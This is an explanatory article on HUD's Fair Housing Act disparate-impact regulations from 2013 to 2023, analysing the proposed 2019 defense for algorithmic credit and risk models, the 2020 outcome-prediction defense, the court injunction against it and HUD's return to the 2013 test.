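# HUD's disparate-impact rule and the proposed defense for algorithmic models, 2013–2026

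## Disparate impact in housing law: the 2013 rule and the 2015 Supreme Court decision

The Fair Housing Act of 1968 is the main United States law against housing discrimination. It covers the sale, rental and financing of homes, and it now prohibits discrimination on seven grounds: race, color, religion, sex, disability, familial status (chiefly, having children at home) and national origin. A group defined by one of these grounds is called a protected class.

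A landlord who turns a family away for being Black violates the Fair Housing Act. This is called disparate treatment, and a plaintiff who alleges it must prove intent. Disparate impact is harm that a neutral-looking practice does disproportionately to a protected class, and it can be shown without proving intent. In 1993, for example, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) found that a mobile home park's limit of three people per home had a disparate impact on families with children. The limit excluded them at more than four times the rate of other households.

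HUD, the federal agency that administers the Act, writes regulations that interpret the law, after giving the public a chance to comment. It also investigates complaints. If the Secretary of HUD issues a charge, the agency prosecutes the case before an administrative law judge on the complainant's behalf. People can also sue in federal court. *NFHA strongly condemns HUD's rollback of rights for disabled residents* (Smith, 2026), a statement from the advocacy group National Fair Housing Alliance, reports more than 32,000 housing discrimination complaints in 2024, 54.6% of them about disability.

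### The 2013 rule

HUD had applied disparate impact to complaints for two decades before *Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard* (2013) put a test into a regulation. By then eleven federal courts of appeals had accepted disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, but they disagreed about how to decide them. One court weighed four factors, and another used different tests for public and private defendants. HUD's own judges had disagreed about which side must prove whether a better alternative exists.

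The regulation, 24 CFR 100.500, adopted a burden-shifting test, an order of proof in three steps:

1. The plaintiff proves that a practice caused, or predictably will cause, a discriminatory effect. This is the prima facie case, which a plaintiff must make before the defendant has to justify anything.
2. The defendant proves that the practice is necessary to achieve one or more "substantial, legitimate, nondiscriminatory interests".
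3. The plaintiff can still win by proving that another practice, with a less discriminatory effect, could serve those interests. The usual name for such a practice is a less discriminatory alternative.

"Discriminatory effect" is HUD's term for disparate impact, but the regulation also uses it for practices that create or perpetuate segregation. If the defendant proves that the practice is necessary and the plaintiff cannot prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists, the practice has a "legally sufficient justification" and is lawful, however large the disparity. This justification is not a defense to a claim of intentional discrimination.

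### A credit cutoff, step by step

Suppose a mortgage lender refuses anyone below a certain credit score. A thousand people from each of two racial groups apply. The lender approves 80% of one group and 56% of the other, a ratio of 0.70.

HUD declined to set a numerical threshold for how large a disparity must be to make a prima facie case. One commenter had proposed a 20 percent difference between groups, but HUD answered that the Act covers too many kinds of practice for any single threshold. The apparent size of a disparity also depends on how it is measured. The lender's approval ratio is 0.70, but it denies one group 2.2 times as often as the other (44% against 20%). If a lender approves 95% of one group and 85% of another, the approval ratio of 0.89 suggests a small disparity, even though the lender denies the second group three times as often. The plaintiff must also tie the gap to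 the cutoff, for instance by showing that the applications failed because of the score and not because of missing paperwork.

The lender then has to justify the cutoff. HUD defined a "substantial" interest as a core interest of the organization that directly relates to what the organization does. "Legitimate" means that the interest is genuine, and "nondiscriminatory" means that the justification does not itself discriminate. Limiting defaults should qualify easily, although HUD refused to list any interest that would always count. It is harder to prove that the cutoff is necessary to limit defaults.

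The regulation requires evidence for this, which "may not be hypothetical or speculative". HUD wanted proof of an actual need rather than "speculation, hypothesis, generalization, stereotype, or fear". Every lender has an interest in being repaid, so if a plausible story about risk were enough, almost any lending rule would pass. One commenter thought this unfair, since a plaintiff may sue over an effect that is only predictable. HUD replied that a prediction needs evidence too. Suppose our lender has evidence that its approved borrowers default at a rate of 3%, and that borrowers below the cutoff defaulted at 9% when it still lent to them.

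If the case stopped there, the lender would win and keep its cutoff. But the plaintiff's expert has tested a different rule, which counts on-time rent payments alongside the score and approves 74% of one group and 62% of the other. On these facts the plaintiff wins, because the new rule reduces the gap in approval rates from 24 percentage points to 12 and raises the ratio of the two rates to 0.84, while the lender still makes 1,360 loans with a 3% default rate.

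The example is easy because the default rate does not change. If it rose to 3.3%, the case would be harder, because the 2013 rule gives no figure for an acceptable increase. HUD said that an alternative would have to address the lender's concerns about credit risk effectively, but it declined to require that the alternative be "equally effective". It also declined to make lenders accept any alternative that would not cause them "undue hardship". The rule leaves the wide range between those two standards to the judge or jury. The plaintiff does not have to show that the lender knew of the alternative and rejected it, because HUD thought that such a requirement would reward lenders for not looking for alternatives.

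Some commenters wanted the lender to prove that no alternative exists, since the lender has the data and the formulas. HUD put the burden on the plaintiff so that neither side would have to prove a negative. HUD answered that plaintiffs could get what they needed through discovery, in which each side of a lawsuit must hand over relevant information, and that a court order could keep trade secrets confidential. This addresses access better than cost, because someone still has to pay an expert to build and test the alternative. Lenders also complained that a firm that could defend its credit scoring or automated underwriting would still have to pay for the lawsuit. HUD replied that it expected no wave of new cases because the law had not changed.

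### The Inclusive Communities decision

All of this assumed that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The U.S. Supreme Court first ruled on that question in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015).

The case concerned federal tax credits that state agencies distribute to developers of low-income housing. The Inclusive Communities Project, a Texas nonprofit that helps low-income families find homes, sued the state's housing department in 2008. It argued that the department kept Dallas segregated by granting too many credits in mostly Black inner-city areas and too few in mostly white suburbs. The trial court relied on two statistics. From 1999 to 2008, the department approved credits for 49.7% of proposed non-elderly units in areas less than 10% white, compared with 37.4% in areas at least 90% white. In Dallas, 92.29% of tax-credit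 units were in census tracts where fewer than half the residents were white. The court then required the department to prove that no less discriminatory alternative existed, and ruled against it when it could not.

HUD issued its rule while the appeal was pending. The rule puts that burden on the plaintiff, so the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, reversed the decision and sent the case back.

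The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that disparate-impact claims exist under the Act. Justice Anthony Kennedy's majority opinion relied largely on the Act's wording, which makes it unlawful to refuse to sell or rent a home, "or otherwise make unavailable or deny" one, because of race or another protected ground. Kennedy read "otherwise make unavailable" as referring to results. The Court had read similar words in employment law the same way, beginning with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which a company required high school diplomas and test scores that it could not relate to its manual jobs. Kennedy also cited Congress's 1988 amendments to the Act. By then, all nine appeals courts to have addressed the question had accepted disparate-impact claims. Congress left the key wording alone and added exemptions, such as one for landlords who exclude people convicted of making or dealing drugs. Such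 an exemption would be pointless if only intentional discrimination were illegal.

Justice Samuel Alito's dissent, which three other justices joined, focuses on a different phrase. The Act forbids acts done "because of" race, and Alito argued that in ordinary English a person acts because of something only if it was a reason for acting. He noted that most first-round picks in the 2015 professional football draft were members of racial minorities, yet nobody would say that teams denied places to white players because of their race. He also worried about the consequences of disparate-impact claims. He cited an appeals court decision that let landlords sue St. Paul, Minnesota, for enforcing its housing code, on the theory that repairs raise rents and higher rents hurt minorities most.

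Alito's argument is good as a point about English, but the employment statutes also say "because of", and the Court had allowed disparate-impact claims under them for decades. Justice Clarence Thomas, in a separate dissent, accepted that the same reasoning applied to the employment statutes and argued that *Griggs* itself was wrong.

The majority shared some of the dissenters' worries and set limits on disparate-impact claims. A plaintiff cannot rely on a statistical disparity alone and must identify a policy of the defendant's that causes it. Kennedy called this a "robust causality" requirement and said it protects defendants from liability for "racial disparities they did not create". A one-time decision about where to put a building may not be a policy. If federal law had left the Texas department with little real choice, the suit should fail. A policy violates the Act only if it is an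 "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary" barrier, a phrase from *Griggs*.

These limits reflect a concern about quotas. A defendant who can lose on numbers alone can protect itself by counting people by race to make the numbers come out even, which would raise serious constitutional questions. Texas went further and argued that disparate-impact liability itself discriminates against white residents, according to *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. The Inclusive Communities Project*, a summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief on the other side. Kennedy did not accept that argument, but he doubted the nonprofit's claim. He reasoned that it is hard to say in general whether building low-income housing in a poor city neighborhood or in a suburb is the discriminatory choice, and that an agency should not face a lawsuit either way. The nonprofit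 had established that the law allows disparate-impact claims, but it still had to go back and prove its own.

### Did the 2013 rule survive intact?

Texas had asked the justices whether disparate-impact claims exist under the Act and, if so, what standards and burdens of proof apply. The order granting review, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Dept. Housing & Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2014), took up only the first question. Kennedy's opinion describes HUD's three steps and cites HUD's explanations on a few points. But the grounds he listed for the holding were the Act's wording, the Court's reading of similar statutes, the 1988 amendments and the Act's purpose, not HUD's rule. The Court therefore recognized the kind of claim that the rule governs without endorsing or striking down the rule's test.

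The Court's decision left room for two readings, and HUD has adopted each at different times. HUD (2019) proposed a stricter test, stressing that the Court had mentioned the 2013 rule without relying on it and had insisted on safeguards at the prima facie stage. On this reading, the rule required too little of plaintiffs and had to be tightened. HUD (2023) returned to the 2013 text, reasoning that the Court's limits dated back to *Griggs* and that the rule had always reflected them.

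The opinion's treatment of the burdens of proof fits the 2013 rule fairly well. The U.S. Supreme Court described the rule as already barring any claim in which something other than the defendant's policy causes the disparity. Kennedy wrote that defendants may keep a policy "if they can prove it is necessary to achieve a valid interest", which places the burden of justification on the defendant, as HUD had done. The Court also expected the plaintiff to show a less discriminatory alternative. The opinion gives some support for tightening the rule as well. Kennedy told courts to examine the prima facie case with care and to resolve these suits promptly, and he remarked that the St. Paul case predated "the cautionary standards announced in this opinion". The word "announced" suggests that the standards were new, although Kennedy wrote elsewhere that this kind of liability "has always been properly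 limited".

Causation is harder to settle. The lender's cutoff is plainly a policy, and it turns a difference in credit scores into a difference in approvals, but the lender did not create the difference in scores. It is therefore unclear whether the 0.70 ratio is a disparity that the lender "did not create." *Griggs* suggests that this is no excuse, since the employer there lost even though it had not created the differences in schooling behind its diploma requirement. Still, Kennedy's opinion does not discuss credit scoring, and a lender could quote its words about causation in good faith.

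## The 2019 proposal for an algorithmic-model defense, and the case for and against it

Before the 2013 rule, two insurance trade associations asked HUD to exempt every insurance practice from disparate-impact claims, according to HUD's *Application of the Fair Housing Act's Discriminatory Effects Standard to Insurance* (2016). As a fallback, one of them proposed a safe harbor for "recognized risk factors", which would protect insurers from liability for using those factors. HUD refused, and in 2016 it explained that it could not define such an exemption precisely enough to prevent disputes over its scope.

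In October 2017 the Treasury Department sided with insurers and recommended that HUD reconsider the rule. It also asked whether the rule might disrupt the supply of homeowners insurance. HUD (2018) then invited comments on six questions, one of which was whether to add "defenses or safe harbors". None of the questions mentioned algorithms. HUD received 1,923 comments, including requests from the credit and insurance industries for exemptions covering underwriting and risk-based pricing. HUD reported that some commenters wanted a safe harbor for complicated models that assess risk or creditworthiness. The rule it proposed on August 19, 2019 in effect contained such a safe harbor, though HUD did not call it one.

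The proposal also made every disparate-impact case harder to bring. A plaintiff would have to allege facts showing that the policy is "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" to achieve a valid interest, that it has a robust causal link to a disparate impact, and that the disparity is significant, harms members of a protected class, and is directly linked to the plaintiff's injury. If the case went further, the defendant would only have to produce evidence that the policy advances a valid interest. The plaintiff would then have to prove that a less discriminatory alternative works equally well without materially greater costs or other burdens. HUD had rejected that standard in 2013. In the mortgage example above, an alternative that raised defaults even slightly would probably fail.

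### The three branches

The model defense applied when a plaintiff blamed a disparity on "a model used by the defendant, such as a risk assessment algorithm". It had three branches, and proving any one of them was a complete defense, even if the plaintiff could offer a better model.

Under the first branch, the defendant must disclose the material factors in the model's inputs and show that they do not rely in any material part on "substitutes or close proxies" for a protected class. The defendant must also show that the model predicts credit risk or some similar valid objective. HUD reasoned that a defendant could use this factor-by-factor analysis to show that the model did not cause the disparity. The plaintiff can respond by identifying a flaw in the analysis.

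HUD's example of a flaw was a factor "correlated with a protected class", which covers far more factors than "close proxy" does. Most inputs to a credit model correlate with race to some degree, because income, wealth and credit history differ between racial groups. The defense would therefore almost never work if any correlation defeated it, and almost always work if only a near-duplicate of race did. "Correlated" appears in the preamble, where HUD explained the proposal, while "close proxies" appears in the regulatory text, which would have become law. HUD defined neither term, and "close proxy" was not among the four examples it gave of terms it was offering to define.

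The preamble also differs from the text in having the defendant show how each factor advances a valid objective. The text requires only that the model as a whole be predictive. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog that welcomed the defense, pointed out that the text's standard would make a lender's testing much easier.

The second branch protects a defendant who uses someone else's model. A "recognized third party that determines industry standards" must produce, maintain or distribute the model, and the defendant must use it as the third party intended, without determining its inputs or methods. HUD argued that a lender may be unable to defend a sensible model because it may have no access to the vendor's inputs or the reasons for them. HUD also argued that a successful suit against the vendor would remove the disparity from the whole industry, while one against a lender would only remove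 the model from that lender. The plaintiff can respond that the suit challenges the defendant's own unusual use, or misuse, of the model.

Under the third branch, the defendant shows that an "objective and unbiased neutral third party" has validated the model. The reviewer must have found that the model is empirically derived, is statistically sound, accurately predicts risk or another valid objective, and does not rely on close proxies. HUD saw this as another way to prove, through a qualified expert, that the model is not the cause of the disparate impact. The plaintiff can argue that the reviewer is not neutral, or that the review is incomplete or otherwise insufficient.

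The lender with the credit-score cutoff did not build the score, so it would invoke the second branch. The plaintiff would reply that the lender chose the cutoff, and a court would have to decide whether choosing a cutoff is part of using a score as intended. If it is, the lender would win regardless of the plaintiff's alternative rule.

### The case for the defense

Lenders' and insurers' trade groups broadly supported the proposal. According to ABA Banking Journal, three associations of banks and housing-finance companies said it "strikes the appropriate balance". But not all supporters argued for the model defense. The Mortgage Bankers Association's 2019 comment to HUD discusses the five elements and the other ways of rebutting a claim but does not mention the model defense.

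The American Financial Services Association, which represents consumer lenders, made the fullest argument for the defense in its 2019 comment to HUD. It wanted all three branches adopted as drafted. It argued that a model that predicts default serves a legitimate objective, so it cannot be "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary". It also argued that if none of the inputs is a proxy for race, robust causality is missing, because the disparity reflects differences that exist outside the lender. The association saw no reason to treat algorithms differently from credit scores and debt-to-income ratios, which may also disadvantage minority applicants but which lenders widely accept because they predict risk.

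The argument about prediction leaves out the third step of the 2013 test. One model may predict default well while another predicts it equally well with half the disparity. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association (2020) made the same omission when it argued, in a submission to a Treasury advisory committee, that the defense merely reflects settled law, under which legitimate business practices are lawful despite their effects. The third step was part of that settled law, and the defense removed it. The association also wrote that every branch of the defense ensures that the model predicts risk, but the second branch concerns who made the model and does not require that it predict risk.

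The argument about causation depends on what counts as causing a disparity. If a lender causes only the disparities that result from using race or a stand-in for race, disparate impact covers little more than disguised intentional discrimination. Some supporters accepted that. Consumer Finance Monitor endorsed focusing on whether models "directly discriminate" and whether they predict risk. But the employer in *Griggs* lost because its diploma requirement measured nothing the jobs required, not because a diploma is a proxy for race. A predictive model does measure something relevant, which is a good reason for a lender to win on justification, but not for concluding that the lender caused no disparity.

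A better, more practical argument for the defense is that most credit models will produce some disparity, and without a numerical threshold a lender could not know in advance that its model was safe. The American Financial Services Association complained that lenders pay to settle weak claims because litigation costs more, and that a mere allegation of discrimination hurts business. A cautious lender might avoid models altogether, and HUD thought this would be a loss because lenders can use models to extend credit to underserved communities. In its 2019 comment to HUD, the National Association of Federally-Insured Credit Unions similarly argued that the defenses could help credit unions adopt technology that improves access to credit.

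Some evidence from mortgage lending supported this. *Reconsideration of HUD's Implementation of the Fair Housing Act's Disparate Impact Standard* (Center for Democracy & Technology et al., 2019), a joint comment from computer scientists, statisticians and rights groups, cited a draft paper on interest rates by Robert Bartlett and colleagues. The draft reported that lenders' algorithms discriminated 40% less than face-to-face lenders but still charged Latino and Black borrowers 5.3 basis points more on purchase mortgages and 2.0 basis points more on refinancing. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so the difference on a $300,000 purchase loan comes to about $159 a year. These draft figures are a reason to let lenders use models, but a weaker reason to exempt models from the disparate-impact test, since they should do better on it than loan officers anyway.

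HUD denied that it was creating a "special exemption" for users of algorithms and described the branches as guidance for complex cases. The denial is hard to accept, because a landlord with a model could have avoided the plaintiff's alternatives, while one with a rule of thumb would have had to face them. It holds only if "model" is read broadly enough to include the rule of thumb. The credit unions' association noted that HUD had left "algorithmic model" undefined, and that most underwriting follows mathematical rules whether a person or a computer does it. Under the broad reading, the defense would cover much of the lending that the Act regulates.

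### Why checking the inputs is not enough

The first and third branches both assume that a model cannot cause a disparity if none of its inputs is a close proxy. This assumption is false, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a lender's model has 25 yes/no inputs. Each is present in 55% of applicants from group A and 45% of applicants from group B, and the inputs are independent within each group. If the lender used only one input and denied everyone who had it, it would approve 45% of group A and 55% of group B, a ratio of 0.82. That passes the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from employment law under which federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The input is also a weak predictor of group membership. If the groups were the same size, guesses based on it would be right 55% of the time.

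Now suppose the model counts the inputs and denies anyone with 13 or more. The chance that an applicant from group A has 12 or fewer is

Σ C(25, k) × 0.55^k × 0.45^(25−k), summed from k = 0 to 12,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k inputs out of 25. This comes to 30.6%. For group B, the two probabilities change places and the answer is 69.4%. The ratio of approval rates has fallen from 0.82 to 0.44, and someone who guessed an applicant's group from the model's decision would now be right 69% of the time.

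On average, applicants from group A have 13.75 of the inputs and applicants from group B have 11.25. That gap grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the random spread around each average grows only with the square root of that number, so adding inputs widens the difference in approval rates. With 101 such inputs and a cutoff of 51, the approval rates would be about 16% and 84%.

Real inputs overlap, so their combined effect is usually smaller than this. They can also cancel out. If 12 of 24 inputs were more common in group A and the other 12 were more common in group B by the same margin, the counts would be distributed identically in both groups, with no disparity. Checking inputs individually can therefore miss a large disparity or flag a model that has none, so someone has to examine the model's results for applicants.

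Ten academics, most of them from the Santa Fe Institute and the University of New Mexico, made this objection in the Interdisciplinary Working Group on Algorithmic Justice's 2019 comment to HUD. They wrote that each input could pass the four-fifths rule while the combination created significant bias, even in simple models such as linear regression. They cited Samuel Yeom, Anupam Datta and Matt Fredrikson (2018), who searched linear regression models for hidden proxies and found that many variables in a predictive policing model together acted as a strong proxy for race, although no single variable was a particularly strong one. The Center for Democracy & Technology and colleagues gave the more familiar example of surname and zip code, which are each weak proxies for race but can be a stronger one together.

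The credit unions' association supported the defense but cited research that strengthens the case against it. In that research, Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argued that a machine-learning system denied the obvious proxies will tend to use less obvious ones. The association drew a different conclusion and warned HUD not to discourage legitimate inputs.

Credit scoring is a large real-world example that both sides can cite. In 2007, the Federal Reserve reported the results of a study Congress had ordered in 2003. It found that the credit characteristics in scoring models do not serve as proxies for race, ethnicity or sex, which would strongly support a lender relying on the first branch of the defense. But it also found that demographic groups have substantially different scores and that the availability and affordability of credit differ between them, so inputs that are not proxies can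 still accompany unequal results. Loan performance also differed between groups, which a lender would cite to justify its scores.

Rieke, Koepke and Janardan (2019), in *Comments to the Department of Housing and Urban Development on Disparate Impact*, written for the technology-policy nonprofit Upturn, pointed to another Federal Reserve finding, that the length of a person's credit history served as a proxy for age in ways that were not easy to fix. This shows that an ordinary input can be a proxy, but it would not have directly helped a fair-housing plaintiff, because age is not one of the Act's seven protected grounds.

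A model can also go wrong because of what it predicts, whatever its inputs. The Center for Democracy & Technology and colleagues described a health-care algorithm that chose patients for an extra-care program. Because its designers had focused on patients' costs, the algorithm underestimated how sick Black patients were and enrolled too few of them, an error that checking the inputs for proxies would not have found.

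### Validation, vendors and access to the model

Under the third branch, a reviewer must confirm that a model predicts accurately and contains no close proxies, but need not measure the disparity or look for a less discriminatory model. A model may predict accurately because it reproduces existing disadvantages. The Center for Democracy & Technology and colleagues gave the example of tenant screening with criminal records. A record may correlate with default, but policing affects who has one. HUD had warned in 2016 that blanket bans on tenants with any arrest or conviction violate the Act.

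HUD seems to have taken the phrases "empirically derived" and "statistically sound" from Regulation B, which governs discrimination in consumer credit. As Rieke and colleagues explained, meeting this standard under Regulation B allows a scoring system to consider an applicant's age directly but does not give it immunity. The working group pointed out that a model that is fair in the Midwest may have a disparate impact in the South, and asked what benchmark data reviewers would use and whether other scientists could reproduce their findings. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC 2019) wanted HUD to require independent audits of all such models and supported publishing the factors and their weights. Under HUD's proposal, by contrast, a defendant would seek a review only when it wanted to use the defense.

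The second branch drew the sharpest criticism, because HUD's reasoning assumed that plaintiffs could sue the vendor instead. Rieke and colleagues replied that the Act does not clearly cover all vendors. The working group expected vendors to argue that they neither rent homes nor make loans, and knew of very little case law against them, though courts took up the question in later suits. If that argument succeeded, nobody would be liable, since the defense protected lenders that used a vendor's model and the vendor could say that the lender had made the decision. The defense would also have given every landlord and lender a reason to buy a model and no reason to test it. If many of them bought the same model, they would repeatedly turn away the same applicants, with nobody liable.

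Contracts already dealt with part of HUD's concern. Rieke and colleagues noted that prominent vendors, including the credit-scoring company FICO, indemnify their customers, meaning they agree to cover the customers' losses. A lender that cannot examine how a score works can at least negotiate for this protection from the vendor.

Lenders have little power to bargain with Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys their mortgages. The credit unions' association said it supported the second branch mainly because many credit unions rely on Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter software and have no control over its inputs. This is the strongest case for the branch, but HUD may not have needed the branch to address it. A separate defense in the proposal covered defendants whose discretion a third party "materially limited", for example through a law or a binding administrative requirement.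 The Mortgage Bankers Association read that defense as covering the standards that Fannie Mae and federal loan insurers impose. If that reading was right, HUD could have protected lenders that had no real choice without also protecting a landlord who picks one screening product out of many.

Under the first branch, the defendant tells the plaintiff the material inputs but not how the model weights or combines them, and the 25-input example shows that the combination is what matters. The working group wrote that outsiders can audit a model without seeing its code if they can feed it fictional applicants and see the results, but vendors' terms of service often forbid this. Plaintiffs would then have to rely on discovery, and the Center for Democracy & Technology and colleagues feared that almost no case would get that far.

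They may have overstated this a little. HUD said that a defendant could also raise the defense at summary judgment, when a court considers evidence from outside the complaint and plaintiffs have often had some discovery. But HUD placed the defense under the heading "Failure to allege a prima facie case", and it discussed plaintiffs' access to discovery only for cases that survive the pleading stage. The first pleading element added to plaintiffs' difficulty. HUD conceded that plaintiffs cannot always know a policy's purpose, and would have let them allege that the policy has no obvious legitimate purpose. Because a credit model's purpose is obvious, a plaintiff would have to allege, before seeing the model, specific facts showing that it is unnecessary.

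The National Fair Housing Alliance's main objection concerned disparate-impact cases generally, not only those involving algorithms. The Center for Democracy & Technology and colleagues reported that Morgan Williams of the Alliance argued the proposal would make even the prototypical cases impossible to bring. The Mortgage Bankers Association thought the burden on plaintiffs was reasonable, because courts read a complaint in the plaintiff's favor at the pleading stage and a plaintiff who has identified a policy will already know something about its usefulness. The second reason is more plausible for a zoning ordinance, which anyone can read, than for a proprietary score.

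HUD also proposed to say that its rules neither require nor encourage anyone to collect data on race or other protected characteristics, and that courts and HUD should draw no adverse inference from the absence of such data. Rieke and colleagues objected that companies often need this data to check a model for disparities. But the American Property Casualty Insurance Association, opposing a separate plan that would have had insurers collect the data, said that collecting it would conflict with standard practice and with some state laws.

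The two sides largely agreed that the defense's terms were too vague. Rieke and colleagues predicted that judges would have to settle statistical disputes over what counts as a "close proxy", and that experts would be unable to offer a consensus. Consumer Finance Monitor raised the same problem from the lenders' side and questioned whether any large national provider would count as a "recognized third party". The credit unions' association asked whether recognition would depend on the number of loans, the number of customers or something else. This vagueness was a serious defect because the defense's main practical attraction was certainty. The association recommended that HUD remove the model defense from the main rule and develop it in a separate rulemaking.

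HUD received more than 45,000 comments on the proposal, according to the American Property Casualty Insurance Association. HUD sent a final rule to the White House for review on May 7, 2020, but the version it published that year did not include the model defense.

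## The 2020 final rule, the injunction and the 2023 reinstatement

HUD published its final rule on September 24, 2020, without the proposed defense for algorithmic models. In the preamble, HUD conceded that the defense was "unnecessarily broad". It also expected the law on algorithms and artificial intelligence to keep developing and thought it premature to address them directly.

HUD kept most of the rest of the 2019 proposal, including the tougher pleading requirements, the lighter burden on defendants and the stricter standard for a plaintiff's alternative. It also deleted its definition of "discriminatory effect", which had covered segregation and effects that had not yet happened but predictably would. In its own administrative cases, HUD would seek civil penalties for disparate impact only from defendants found in the previous five years to have intentionally discriminated in housing.

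### The outcome-prediction defense

HUD replaced the model defense with an outcome-prediction defense that had not appeared in the proposal. A federal judge quoted the new defense in full when blocking the rule a month later (Mastroianni, 2020, *Memorandum and Order Regarding Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*). The defendant must show that the policy is "intended to predict an occurrence of an outcome", that the prediction "represents a valid interest", and that the predicted outcome "does not or would not have a disparate impact" on a protected class. The comparison is with "similarly situated individuals" outside the class, a phrase the rule's text does not define.

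A lender predicts default, so a court applying the defense would compare default rates, even though the applicants are suing over approvals. HUD reasoned in the preamble that if a lender's model were too strict toward a protected class, the members it approved would default less often than other borrowers, because they had met an unnecessarily high standard. If they default as often or more often, the model was not too strict.

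With a thousand applicants from each group, the lender that approves 80% of one group and 56% of the other makes 800 loans to the first and 560 to the second. If both groups of borrowers default at 3%, the defense points toward no liability, despite the approval ratio of 0.70. If the second group's borrowers default at only 1.5%, then on HUD's reasoning the model has overstated their risk and the defense should fail. A lender this small would struggle to tell the two situations apart, because the difference between 24 defaults among 800 borrowers and eight among 560 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

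The comparison also leaves out the applicants the lender rejected. Suppose 30 of the 200 rejected applicants in the first group and 150 of the 440 in the second had short credit histories and would have defaulted at a rate of only 2%. Lending to these 180 people would raise the lender's approval rates to 83% and 71%, respectively, and slightly lower its overall default rate. The equal 3% default rates don't show this, because nobody observes whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The words "would not" in the rule might let a party estimate whether they would have, but HUD's explanation relies on borrowers who received loans.

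Average default rates also don't show whether a lender used the same cutoff for both groups. Suppose half of the first group's borrowers have a 1% chance of default and half have a 5% chance, while every borrower in the second group has a 3% chance. Both groups default at 3%, yet the lender could be accepting 5% risks from the first group and refusing 4% risks from the second. Comparing averages can wrongly count against the lender too. Suppose it accepts anyone whose risk is 5% or less. If seven-eighths of the second group's borrowers have a 1% risk and the rest have a 5% risk, that group will default at 1.5%, while the first still defaults at 3%. The defense would then fail, even though the lender held everyone to the same standard. Economists call the difficulty of inferring a lender's standard from average outcomes the problem of inframarginality.

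The outcome-prediction defense was narrower than the model defense in one important way, because a plaintiff could defeat it with a less discriminatory alternative that "would result in the same outcome" without materially greater costs or other burdens. The wording is poor, since an alternative that approves different people does not have the same outcome in the ordinary sense. If "outcome" means the default rate, though, the plaintiff could defeat the defense with the rule that counts rent payments, which also produced 3% defaults, as long as the rent data did not cost the lender materially more.

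### The Massachusetts injunction

The rule was due to take effect on October 26, 2020. Four days after HUD published it, the Massachusetts Fair Housing Center and Housing Works, two organizations that help victims of housing discrimination, sued in federal court in Massachusetts. Theirs was one of three suits against the rule (Consumer Finance Monitor, *Massachusetts federal court stays effective date and enjoins enforcement of HUD final*, 2020). The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in California, and Open Communities Alliance, a Connecticut civil rights group, sued in its home state.

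HUD argued that the Massachusetts plaintiffs had no standing, meaning no concrete injury that entitled them to sue. Judge Mark Mastroianni disagreed because the Center had given evidence that under the new rule it would spend more on preparing disparate-impact cases, abandon some that were viable under the 2013 rule, and rewrite its training programs. Only one plaintiff needed standing, and it could sue before the harm occurred.

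The plaintiffs made three arguments under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. They said the rule was contrary to law, that it was "arbitrary and capricious", and that HUD had adopted the outcome-prediction defense without first letting the public comment on it. Mastroianni addressed only the second argument and found it likely to succeed.

HUD's two main reasons for the rule were that it matched *Inclusive Communities* and made the law clearer. The judge thought both sides had exaggerated on the first point. The phrase "arbitrary, artificial, and unnecessary" came from the Supreme Court, and the plaintiffs had ignored a 2017 decision in which the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, required plaintiffs to allege something similar in their complaints. But the judge knew of no judicial decision containing the outcome-prediction defense or the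 requirement that an alternative impose no materially greater costs. These changes risked "effectively neutering" disparate-impact liability, and HUD seemed not to have justified them adequately. The judge also thought the rule's undefined terms and "perplexing defenses" made the law less clear.

An agency may adopt a defense that no court has recognized, but the novelty of the outcome-prediction defense was a problem for HUD because it had presented the rule largely as an application of existing law. The judge did not examine how the defense would work, so the opinion is less useful as a guide to whether it was sound. The judge also did not reach the serious argument about public comment. The public had commented at length on the 2019 proposal, but that proposal contained a different defense.

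HUD had included a clause meant to save the rest of the rule if a court blocked part of it, but on October 25, a day before the rule would have taken effect, the judge stayed all of it and barred HUD from enforcing it. The 2013 rule remained in force.

HUD appealed in December 2020, then dropped the appeal in February 2021 after the change of administration, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Massachusetts Fair Housing Center v. HUD*. The plaintiffs dismissed their suit in February 2024, so the case ended with a preliminary ruling but no final decision on whether the 2020 rule was lawful.

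### HUD returns to the 2013 text

On January 26, 2021, President Joe Biden ordered HUD to examine the effects of the 2020 rule. That June, HUD proposed restoring the 2013 text (Federal Register, 2021). It argued that the Supreme Court's decision in *Inclusive Communities* had not changed how plaintiffs must plead their cases, because the case reached the Court after a full trial and the parties had not argued about pleading. HUD added that plaintiffs in the zoning cases the Court had praised as the "heartland" of disparate-impact law would have lost under the 2020 rule, because before discovery they had no specific facts showing that the policies were arbitrary.

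Courts had disagreed about what *Inclusive Communities* required. The Federal Register notice cites the Second Circuit's view that the Supreme Court "implicitly adopted HUD's approach" and the Fifth Circuit's contrary view that the Court had announced a more demanding test. HUD said that most courts to consider the question had found the 2013 rule consistent with the decision.

HUD received 10,113 comments and issued the final rule on March 31, 2023, effective May 1. The rule rescinded the 2020 rule and restored the three-step test from 2013. HUD said it would choose the 2013 test even if the law allowed the 2020 one, because the 2013 test was workable and struck a better balance between plaintiffs and defendants.

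HUD rejected the outcome-prediction defense because it found the defense unclear and without basis in case law. It was also concerned that the defense could exempt much of lending and insurance, where companies increasingly rely on algorithms to predict outcomes, although even in 2020 HUD had said that a general waiver for insurers would be inappropriate. HUD also thought that the phrase "similarly situated individuals" led to the wrong comparison and that the defense "would fail to consider the reasons why disparities are observed". HUD did not develop that last point, but the example of borrowers with short credit histories illustrates it, because equal default rates do not explain why the lender rejected so many more people from one group.

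A plaintiff could still have offered an alternative, so the claim that the defense would amount to an exemption is somewhat overstated. But some commenters said this might have meant little in practice, because there is no agreed measure of a predictive model's accuracy and a plaintiff could not easily show that an alternative performs as well. The plaintiff would also need to know how the defendant's model works, which companies usually keep secret.

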